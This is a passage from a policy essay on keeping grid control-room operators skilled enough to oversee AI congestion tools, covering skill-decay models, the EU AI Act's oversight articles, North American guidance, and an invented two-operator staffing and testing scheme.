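The formula shows why practice disappears when the checker is strong. While the weak checker is working, raising operator skill (K) from 0 to 1 increases detection from 47% to 59%. While the strong checker is working, the same gain in skill adds only about 0.2 percentage points, because the checker already finds almost everything. If either checker fails, the gain raises detection from 13% to 30%. An organisation with the strong checker is therefore paying for skill that is useful almost only when the checker fails, and it finds little of that skill worth the money.

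That decision can be reasonable if the only aim is to miss fewer errors on average. Over a long run that includes failures, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weak checker misses 15.0%. But during failures, the organisation with the strong checker misses 41.3%, while the other misses 23.0%. A regulator concerned about blackouts may care more about the figures for failures, because one error missed during a failure could affect millions of people.

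A minimum skill requirement need not cancel out the benefit of better software. Gan and Gan calculated the cost of always being able to detect at least half of errors without the checker. If every organisation starts with the same skill, the optimised cost per period without this requirement is 1.203 with the medium checker and 0.701 with the strong one. The requirement adds nothing to the first figure and raises the second by 0.106 to 0.807, which is still a third less than the cost with the medium checker.

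The case for a minimum is stronger when other people bear most of the harm. In another version of the illustration, an organisation with the medium checker pays for only 30% of the damage its errors cause. It then keeps less than a quarter as much skill and, when the checker first fails, detects 23% of errors instead of 50%. A grid company is also unlikely to pay the full cost of a blackout.

The model assumes that better software makes extra human skill less valuable while the software works. Some tools could instead make skill more valuable, for example by giving experts information that beginners can't interpret. The model also leaves out automation bias and loss of situation awareness, which could cause problems when operators take over.

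### Skill that has to last until training takes effect

A company might plan to retrain its operators if the software becomes unavailable. That works only if they can manage until the training takes effect. With K* as the skill required, q as the share of skill that survives each period and L as the number of periods before new training starts to help, the starting skill has to be at least:

K = K* / q^(L - 1)

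In Gan and Gan's example, the organisation needs a skill level of 1 and loses 10% of its skill each period, and training takes four periods to help. An organisation that starts at exactly 1 falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729, so it is below the required level for three of the four periods. To still be at 1 in the fourth period, it has to start at 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.372.

The time unit and the 10% loss are hypothetical too. Nobody has measured how quickly grid operators lose the ability to devise a remedy, so a regulator can't use 1.372 as a safety margin.

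The extra 37% applies to K, the model's measure of skill, not to test scores. Suppose operators must detect at least 50% of errors without the checker throughout the four periods, again with 5% false alarms. They need a K of about 3.37 at the start to still have about 2.46 at the end. A K of 3.37 corresponds to detecting about 60% of errors, so the pass mark before a failure would have to be about ten percentage points higher than the level the company wants to guarantee.

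How much this matters depends on how long the software is unavailable. In a short emergency like the one in 2003, operators would have no time to lose noticeable skill or to train, so they would have to rely on the skills they had when it began. If a company withdrew its software for several months because of a security flaw, its operators would have to devise remedies every day. That practice could slow or stop the decline in their skills, so they would need a smaller reserve than the formula gives.

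The buffer is most useful when operators get little practice and training is slow, such as when experienced operators retire and their replacements need a year to qualify. A company needs a smaller buffer if training is already under way. For example, if two recruits are due to qualify next month, the company can count on their skills from then on.

Gan and Gan suggest that organisations adopt three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided work, a regular unaided test, and supervised practice for anyone who falls short. They would base the minimum on how many errors people need to detect rather than on a number of hours.

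A test alone would often miss a gradual decline in skill. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of the skill measure is about 0.8 for an organisation with the medium checker. If its operators stopped practising and training, their skill would fall by only about 0.37 in one period. A company that waited for a clear fall in test results could therefore leave operators without enough practice for several periods, whereas a log of unaided work would show the shortfall in practice in the first period.

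## What AI law and guidance require of human overseers

Most of the staffing, training and rest rules described so far don't mention AI. Most of the newer laws and guidance on AI call for human oversight, but they are much less specific about how many overseers a control room needs or how a company keeps them able to do the job.

### What makes oversight effective

Human oversight is effective if a person can notice when an AI system goes wrong and can prevent or limit the harm. In 2024, Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions for this. In a grid control room, they would mean roughly the following:

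- The operator has the power to change the outcome. They can reject a plan while there is still time to do something else.
- The operator can see and understand what matters, including the state of the grid and the data behind the recommendation.
- The operator has enough self-control to act on their own judgement, which may not be true at the end of a night shift.
- The operator intends to catch errors, and isn't just trying to clear a queue of recommendations.

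A button for approving or rejecting plans meets part of the first condition and none of the others. Gan and Gan similarly argue that neither hours of training nor mandatory clicks by a human show that people have the skill to check the work.

The share of recommendations that operators accept is also a poor measure. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and five are wrong:

| Operator | Wrong plans rejected | Sound plans rejected | Acceptance rate |
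|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 5 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Rejects five plans for bad reasons | 0 | 5 | 99.5% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The best and worst overseers in this table have almost the same acceptance rate, so an inspector could tell them apart only by knowing which plans were wrong.

### Which infrastructure the EU AI Act covers

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. The Act's main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these, including AI intended as a safety component in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

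*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, clarified what a safety component is. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for non-safety purposes such as efficiency, convenience or better performance doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

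The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May before the amendment, take a narrow view. They require the AI to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity directly, and exclude tools that only inform, support or optimise. These are some of their examples:

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on critical functions such as grid stability | Forecasting demand; warning the control room of likely outages |
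| Water | Monitoring water pressure | No example given |
| Gas | No example given | Predicting when pipelines need maintenance |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing how it is managed |

The guidelines also limit the category to organisations that a member state has designated as critical under a separate EU directive. They leave out oil, hydrogen and the nuclear parts of power stations.

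Air traffic control isn't on the Annex III list either, because aviation has its own legislation. Under the amended law, the Commission must take the Act's design requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. Those requirements include Article 14, on designing systems for human oversight, but not Article 26, on the people who oversee them.

### What designers and employers must do

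Article 14 applies to the provider, usually the company that develops the system. A grid company that builds a tool and puts it into service under its own name is a provider too. The design has to enable the people overseeing a high-risk system to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and spot signs that it isn't working properly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
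- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

An on-screen warning might be enough to keep operators "aware" of automation bias, even though, as described earlier, warnings do little to prevent it.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers before it starts using the system at their workplace. "Necessary support" could be read to include enough colleagues and enough time, but the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight. As Gan and Gan point out, the Act doesn't specify how overseers should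 stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could manage without it.

Article 4, on AI literacy, covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Originally, companies had to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the amendment, they have to take measures to support its development but don't have to guarantee any particular level. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), this means companies keep records of training and awareness programmes but don't certify individuals. The law firm adds that deployers of high-risk systems still have to meet the stricter requirements of Article 26. An operator who knows a lot about AI may still be unable to relieve an overload without it.

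### When the duties apply

The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in November 2025, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late. The dates are now:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025, in its weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III systems, including those for grids | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
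| High-risk duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

No grid company therefore has to comply with Article 14 or 26 yet, and some tools may never be covered. A high-risk system already in service on 2 December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that. The exemption applies to the type and model, so a supplier that has sold one unit by then can keep selling identical ones without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they would otherwise be exempt, but it is unclear whether a state-owned grid company would count as a public authority.

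This gives companies a reason to install tools before the deadline and then avoid major redesigns, even ones that would help operators catch errors.

### A tool that only advises

Suppose a grid company installs a new congestion tool in 2028 that works like GridOptions, and operators accept 99.5% of the tool's recommendations. Whether Articles 14 and 26 apply depends on several questions.

One question is whether GridOptions counts as AI under the AI Act. The Act's definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers software that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as recommendations. GridOptions searches for good switching plans without using a trained model. The amended Act lists systems based on "search and optimisation" as a type of AI, but Commission guidance from February 2025 excludes some conventional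 optimisation software, so GridOptions could fall inside or outside the definition.

It is also unclear whether the congestion tool is a safety component, because it resembles both an example that is high-risk and one that isn't. The European Commission's web page *Critical Infrastructure*, which repeats the draft examples, treats detecting anomalies as high-risk when it supports decisions about load distribution or grid stability, but not when anomalies are detected "so that they are checked by the human operator".

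The provider has some control over whether the tool qualifies, because it defines the tool's intended purpose. It could describe the tool as a way to cut redispatch costs, which sounds like optimisation, or to prevent overloads, which sounds like safety. Under either description, the tool would still qualify if its failure endangered people. Operators almost always accept its switching plans, so a bad one could contribute to a blackout.

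The Commission's reasons for excluding outage warnings don't fit this case well. According to the draft, a false warning doesn't cause an outage, and the operator decides what to do. That reasoning doesn't cover a failure to warn, as happened at FirstEnergy in 2003. A congestion tool can also do harm when it is wrong, because operators carry out its plans.

The argument is also circular, because if the tool is not classed as high-risk on the grounds that an operator checks its advice, Article 26 no longer requires that operator to be competent to check it. The company would still have to follow grid rules on training and certification, but as described earlier, those rules don't require operators to show they can work without the tool.

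If the tool does count as high-risk, it could probably satisfy Article 14 by showing operators several options, their effects on the grid and the age of the forecast, and by letting operators reject every option. A stop button would be easy to provide because the tool does not directly control any switches. After someone presses it, the grid's safety depends on what the operators can do without the tool.

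Under Article 26, the company could cite its operators' certificates, their course on the tool and their authority to reject its plans. The 99.5% acceptance rate wouldn't in itself breach either article. An inspector could argue that "necessary competence" includes being able to recognise a bad plan, but would have no pass mark to apply. The duties would give weak protection against skill loss, but they would still be useful because the company would have to name and train its overseers and keep records that an inspector could ask for.

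### Guidance in North America

NERC's November 2024 white paper, which distinguished three modes of AI in the control room, says the operator should have the final input on AI-generated actions. It also makes recommendations on operator training and simulation. These recommendations are sensible but not mandatory, and having the final input doesn't ensure that operators can use that authority well.

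NERC had been more optimistic about less experienced operators earlier that year. In April 2024, it told the US energy department in its *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* that AI tools would let them do the work of more senior ones. This could ease a shortage of skilled staff that NERC described as an emerging risk. But if a less experienced operator has the final input on a plan that only a senior operator could have devised, they may not be able to tell when it is wrong. The comments set no minimum experience for such work.

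In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and other allied agencies published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers and equipment that run physical processes. The agencies advise companies to keep people involved in important decisions and to plan for AI failures. They also warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The document comes closer than the AI Act to addressing how well staff perform without AI, but it is voluntary and sets no schedule for practice.

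The United States has few binding rules. A 2025 Montana law requires a risk management policy when an AI system wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility, but a company could argue that the law doesn't cover a tool that only advises. The most relevant federal rule of 2026 was probably the NRC's Part 53, which applies only to reactors, whether or not a plant's automation counts as AI.

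### Who should set the numbers

None of these laws or documents sets a minimum number of control room operators, hours of practice or hours of rest. The AI Act does set a minimum headcount for one other use, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition on camera footage. Under Article 14, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a high-risk system of this kind before anyone acts on it, with exceptions including some police and border uses.

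The main argument for leaving numbers to sector regulators is that the work varies widely. The AI Act covers school admissions as well as power grids, and even among reactors the right crew depends on the design. A sector regulator is more likely to know which emergencies a crew must handle and to have inspectors who can judge a simulator test. Numbers in an AI law would also leave out conventional software, such as FirstEnergy's alarm system, because they would apply only to software that legally counts as AI.

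The argument against leaving the numbers to sector regulators is that they may not set any. NERC's standards set no minimum crew size, rest period or amount of emergency training, and the EU's grid guideline sets no minimum amount of training. An AI law that defers to these bodies can therefore leave the numbers to employers, who save money by choosing low ones. The biometric rule shows that lawmakers can set a number for a specific task.

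The best source of rules may differ for staffing, practice and rest. A general labour law already limits the hours of European grid operators, and this works because people need sleep whatever their job. Staffing and practice depend much more on the work, so they are better left to a sector regulator, provided that it sets a minimum or makes companies justify their own. European countries could also set their own rules, because the AI Act allows national laws and collective agreements that give workers more protection when their employers use AI.

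## How minimum requirements could be set for an AI-assisted grid control room

A regulator setting minimum staffing, practice and rest for grid operators who use AI would find little to copy. Unions, government agencies and researchers have all made relevant proposals, but none appears to specify how many grid operators each shift should have or how many hours they should practice without AI.

### Published proposals

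Unions have come closest to proposing a fixed crew size. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the Teamsters are backing a Massachusetts bill that would require a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle. A similar rule for the grid would require at least one operator in the control room, but one person might not be enough in an emergency.

Union members at the Portland Water District in Maine have proposed contract language to keep critical oversight with trained local operators when technology changes. According to Maine AFL-CIO, they had heard that the district might explore more automation, remote control or outsourcing within two years. They say they don't oppose modernisation. A minimum headcount alone would not guarantee local oversight, because a company could meet it with contractors in another state.

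Government agencies have concentrated on the equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published by CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, advises companies to set performance thresholds below which they stop using the AI, and to have a way of returning to manual work or conventional automation. Returning to manual work requires people who can still do it, but the agencies let companies decide how many.

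The researchers' proposals address skill more directly. Gan and Gan would adapt the reactor rules on practice and testing, though they don't present this as a finished standard. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided practice, enforced breaks, and rotation between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They also suggest planting known errors in the AI's output and giving anyone who misses one a break, different work or retraining.

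Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the results in performance reviews. The Utility Workers Union of America complains in *Staying Ready in the Age of AI* (2025) that some companies already use AI to spy on and discipline staff. A rule that requires tests should therefore also limit how else employers can use the results.

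### The argument for minimums

The evidence on workload, skill and fatigue supports a more specific argument for minimums in grid control rooms. It is an inference from that evidence, not a published proposal, and it has four premises:

1. A grid company relies on people when the tool fails or meets a case outside its range.
2. The tool lowers the average workload more than the peak.
3. Operators become less alert on quiet watches and lose skill without practice.
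4. Employers left to themselves will keep too little skill and too few people in reserve.

If all four are true, a company should have to keep enough rested and practised operators on shift to handle an emergency without the tool.

#### Relying on people when the tool fails

AI may soon handle emergencies better than people do. The agencies wrote in 2025 that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment, but AI has improved quickly since then. Mitchell and colleagues respond to a similar claim, that better-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete. They say nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would require, but that objection will hold only until somebody does.

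Suppose a future system resolves 99% of emergencies and an unaided crew resolves 80%. The system should take the lead, but the crew is still useful if it can resolve some of the 1% that the system doesn't. If it resolves half of them, failures fall from ten in 1,000 emergencies to five. If the system failed only once in 100,000 emergencies, the same crew would prevent one failure in 200,000, and its salaries would be hard to justify. The first premise could then stop being true, and a good rule would allow for that, but the system's record would have to include emergencies that cut off its measurements or power.

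Conventional software might also replace people by automatically disconnecting some customers or rearranging the network when the AI tool is down. Gan and Gan accept that an organisation may need few or no people in reserve if it has a second way of checking, can safely delay the decision or suspend the service, or can get expert help in time. A grid company can't suspend its service, but it can postpone maintenance and load its lines more lightly until the tool is back.

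Existing automatic protection isn't enough to justify a smaller crew, because power lines that disconnect themselves can spread a blackout, as happened in 2003. A company would have a good case for a smaller crew if it had a scheme that cut demand early enough to prevent this and that passed tests with the AI tool's data cut off.

Operators can also be more cautious while the tool is down. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the organisation with the medium checker detects 50% of errors unaided if it wrongly rejects 5% of sound work, and 79% if it wrongly rejects 20%. For a grid company, more caution would mean rejecting more sound switching plans and paying for more redispatch. Operators would need less skill, but they would still have to judge each plan.

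#### Average and peak workload

ERCOT expects decision support to help its operators decide faster and with better information in critical moments. If it does, peak workload will fall along with average workload. This is plausible for a tool that uses live data, but less so for one like GridOptions.

But a better tool doesn't reduce the peak while the tool is off. If emergencies and tool failures are unrelated, the company may need its extra operator for only a few minutes a year. Paying five or six salaries for those minutes makes sense only because they could end in a large blackout. If a company had long records showing that its tool kept working through emergencies, this premise would be a much weaker reason for a larger crew.

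#### Whether operators really lose skill

The evidence for this premise is the weakest. The colonoscopy studies disagree, and nobody has published long-run results for grid operators.

People may also learn how far to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues consider this objection and reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the person has to follow and authorise. By that distinction, GridOptions is closer to a search engine because it displays options and leaves the switching to the operator. Operators are therefore more likely to adapt to GridOptions than to an agent that acts on its own.

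The agencies' guidance lists keeping people trained as a benefit of involving them in decisions, although it also warns of skill loss. Involvement probably does help operators stay practised at comparing plans and operating switches, but helps much less with diagnosing problems and devising remedies.

Since nobody knows how fast these skills fade, a practice requirement should start modest and change with operators' results on tests taken without the AI. If scores stayed level for several years, the regulator could reduce the required practice hours. The evidence on night-time alertness is much stronger than the evidence on skill loss.

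#### What employers would do on their own

Even without a staffing rule, grid companies have reasons to avoid blackouts, because they can lose revenue and face penalties. They also know their own networks better than a regulator does, so making them pay for more of the damage blackouts cause might work better than telling them how many people to employ.

In Gan and Gan's model, however, even an organisation that pays for all the damage lets practice lapse when its checker is good enough. An organisation that pays for only 30% of it has more reason to avoid a minimum as the checker improves. A requirement to catch half of errors unaided would add 0.030 per period to its costs with the weak checker, 0.117 with the medium one and 0.190 with the strong one.

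Liability also works only if a company can estimate how often its tool will fail at a bad time. Gan and Gan point out that an organisation's history seldom shows this, because long interruptions are rare. A regulator can require operators to have a certain level of unaided skill without knowing how often they will need it.

The size of a staffing shortage depends on who calculates the target, as a dispute over air traffic control shows. FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* sets out a three-year strategy to expand the workforce, but it also lowers the staffing target. According to AVBrief's *Union Says Peak Controller Hiring Will Continue*, the maximum target fell from 14,500 controllers to about 12,600, when there were about 11,000 certified controllers. The new calculation alone cut the apparent shortage from about 3,500 to about 1,600.

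PolitiFact describes two rival methods for setting air traffic controller staffing. The FAA uses traffic data to calculate staffing levels for each facility, takes the largest figure for each and adds them up. The controllers' union prefers a method that starts from the hours controllers spend at their positions on a typical busy day and includes a survey of facility leaders. FLYING's *ATCs Left Out of FAA Staffing Model Change, Union Says* reports that the FAA drew up its plan without the union.

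The union blames a similar plan 12 years earlier for today's shortage. It has an interest in a higher target, so the dispute doesn't prove that the FAA's is too low. But a grid staffing rule should specify how to calculate the number of operators, or an employer could eliminate a shortage on paper by changing the formula.

#### Old designs and scarce staff

Two more objections apply even if all four premises are true. One is that a minimum can outlast the technology it was written for, as NuScale found with the NRC's 1983 staffing table. A grid regulator could reduce this problem by defining the minimum as the crew needed to handle the worst credible event with the tool off. A new design that left less work in that event would then need fewer people.

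The other objection is that there aren't enough qualified operators. In *People are critical infrastructure, too*, Hirniak (2026) warns that utilities could lose talent to technology companies. Hirniak runs a staffing firm with a commercial interest in the subject, but NERC also sees a shortage of skilled staff as an emerging risk.

Faster training would help, and the FAA says that advanced simulators can cut training time for new air traffic controllers by up to 27%, though grid operators might save less. Practice could also replace some of the training that operators already need. PNNL, for example, encourages utilities to take part in its simulator courses by offering credit towards NERC certification. A regulator could phase the minimum in over several years and require companies that are still short of staff to carry less power on their lines.

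### An invented control room with two seats

The following control room is an illustration. The company, the event and the task times are all invented.

The company uses a tool like GridOptions. Its worst credible event is a storm that disconnects two lines while the tool is down. A third line is now overloaded and will disconnect itself in 30 minutes. The operators have this work to do:

| Task | Operator A | Operator B |
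|---|---|---|
| Find the best way to relieve the line: diagnosis | 8 minutes | |
| Devise and check a remedy | 9 minutes | |
| Carry out the switching | 6 minutes | |
| Call neighbouring control rooms | | 10 minutes |
| Deal with other alarms | | 9 minutes |
| Send out repair crews and keep the log | | 5 minutes |
| Total | 23 minutes | 24 minutes |

Two operators can finish 47 minutes of work within 30 minutes, but one can't, so the room needs two operators on duty day and night. Operator B has six minutes to spare, so anyone on a break has to be able to return within six minutes. Losing the alarms or phones as well would require a separate analysis, and probably a third operator.

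#### People and practice

Each seat takes about 5.4 people under the earlier assumptions about leave, sickness and training. The company then gives every operator another 80 hours a year to practise with the tool off, which leaves 1,540 hours on shift:

people per seat = 8,760 / 1,540 = 5.7

The two seats now need 11.4 operators instead of 10.8, so the company employs 12 instead of 11. Those 12 can work 18,480 hours on shift, and staffing the seats takes 17,520, which leaves 960 hours to cover gaps such as unexpected illness.

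No study shows that 80 hours is the right amount. It is about 5% of an operator's time on shift, which is manageable, and test results would show whether to raise or lower it.

#### Hours of work

The company adopts the work-hour limits for US reactor operators, including the 16-hour maximum in any 24 hours and the 54-hour weekly average. Reactor operators, like grid operators, monitor a mostly quiet system through the night, and an inspector can check these limits against timesheets. The pipeline rule would be weaker because each company sets its own maximum.

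The company leaves out the looser limits for reactor outages. It adds the air traffic rule of 12 hours off before and after a midnight shift, and applies it to all night shifts. Suppose an operator due to finish at 07:00 stays until 09:00. They could start again at 19:00 under the reactor rule, but must wait until 21:00 under the 12-hour rule.

An hours limit can't replace the staffing minimum. Staffing two seats around the clock takes 336 hours a week, and seven people averaging 54 hours could cover that if nobody took leave or fell ill. This schedule would comply with the limit on average weekly hours but leave little time for practice.

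#### The pass mark

Twice a year, each of the six regular pairs works through ten unseen variations of the emergency in a simulator with the tool off. Some involve conditions outside the tool's range because, as Gan and Gan point out, a checker can fail when the work has changed, leaving people with unfamiliar cases. A pair clears a scenario if it relieves the overload within 30 minutes without causing another, and passes if it clears at least eight of the ten. Each round takes about five hours, so both fit easily within the 80 hours.

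Ten scenarios separate strong pairs from weak ones fairly well. A pair that would clear 90% of such events in the long run has a 93% chance of passing, while a pair that would clear only 60% has a 17% chance. With five scenarios and a pass mark of four, the weaker pair would have a 34% chance of passing.

If a pair fails, the company takes these steps:

- From their next shift, a third operator who has passed joins them, or the company splits them up and puts each with a colleague who has passed. An extra operator who couldn't diagnose the fault either would be little help.
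- Both operators complete 40 hours of supervised shift work, the amount US reactor operators need after too little recent practice. During those hours they devise their own remedy before opening the tool.
- They take a new test within 30 days. If they fail again, neither works at a control desk until they pass.

If two or more pairs fail in the same round, the company adds a third operator to every shift until enough pairs have passed a retest. If all six pairs could clear 90% of such events, two or more would fail by chance in only about 6% of rounds, so the company should look for a fault in its training. The 960 spare hours would fill a third seat for 40 days, leaving none to cover illness.

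### Three ways to write the rule

A regulator could turn these numbers into a rule in at least three ways. This is how each would work in the invented control room:

| Form of rule | Normal requirement | When the tool is updated | When the tool is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed numbers | Two seats and 80 practice hours | Nothing changes | Two operators are present, but they may be out of practice |
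| Numbers tied to unaided tests | Any crew and amount of practice that passes the test | The company repeats the test early if operators' tasks have changed | The crew has shown that it can cope, but may have no cover for illness |
| Fixed numbers that evidence can relax | Two seats and 80 practice hours, unless the regulator approves less | Any approval lapses until the company has repeated its tests | The full crew returns from the next shift; until then, a smaller crew relies on skills it has shown in tests |

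Fixed numbers are the easiest to inspect, but a company could comply with two operators who haven't devised a remedy for months.

Requirements based on test results come closer to securing what the public needs, a crew that can cope. However, the company has a reason to choose easy scenarios, and a weak crew sometimes passes by luck. A regulator that used them would have to set the scenarios itself or have someone independent do so.

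Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a supplier can change how an AI tool behaves without altering the baseline that utilities record under CIP-010, a NERC standard on changes to computer systems. If a rule required new tests after each update, a utility might therefore not know that it needed to repeat them.

The company could require suppliers to announce every update and run the tool on a fixed set of past cases after each one. Gan and Gan also recommend scoring the checker separately on new cases from current work, because a fall in its score can reveal a failure that nobody has reported. Under the agencies' guidance, suppliers would disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice, and the company would be able to switch AI features off.

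Staffing and practice requirements are best set as fixed numbers that can be relaxed if the evidence supports it. Like EASA's approach to single-pilot flights, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants fewer people. It also lets a company benefit from better designs.

Suppose the invented company wants only one operator at night. A better AI tool wouldn't justify this, because the operator would still have 47 minutes of work with the tool off. Conventional software that kept working while the tool was off might help. If that software cut the calls to two minutes and the other alarms to three, and another office sent out the repair crews and kept the log, 28 minutes of work would remain.

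The company would then have to test the smaller crew. If the crew cleared 29 unseen scenarios in a row, that would show with 95% confidence that it could clear more than 90% of such events. If it failed one, it would have to clear 45 of 46. A lone operator could still fall ill or fall asleep, so the regulator should refuse a one-person crew unless a second qualified person was close enough to notice and take over.

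Approvals should also expire, and the company should need new test results to renew them, so that a temporary approval doesn't run on as the outage allowance at Palisades did. The limits on working hours should be harder to relax than the other numbers, because new software doesn't change how much sleep operators need.
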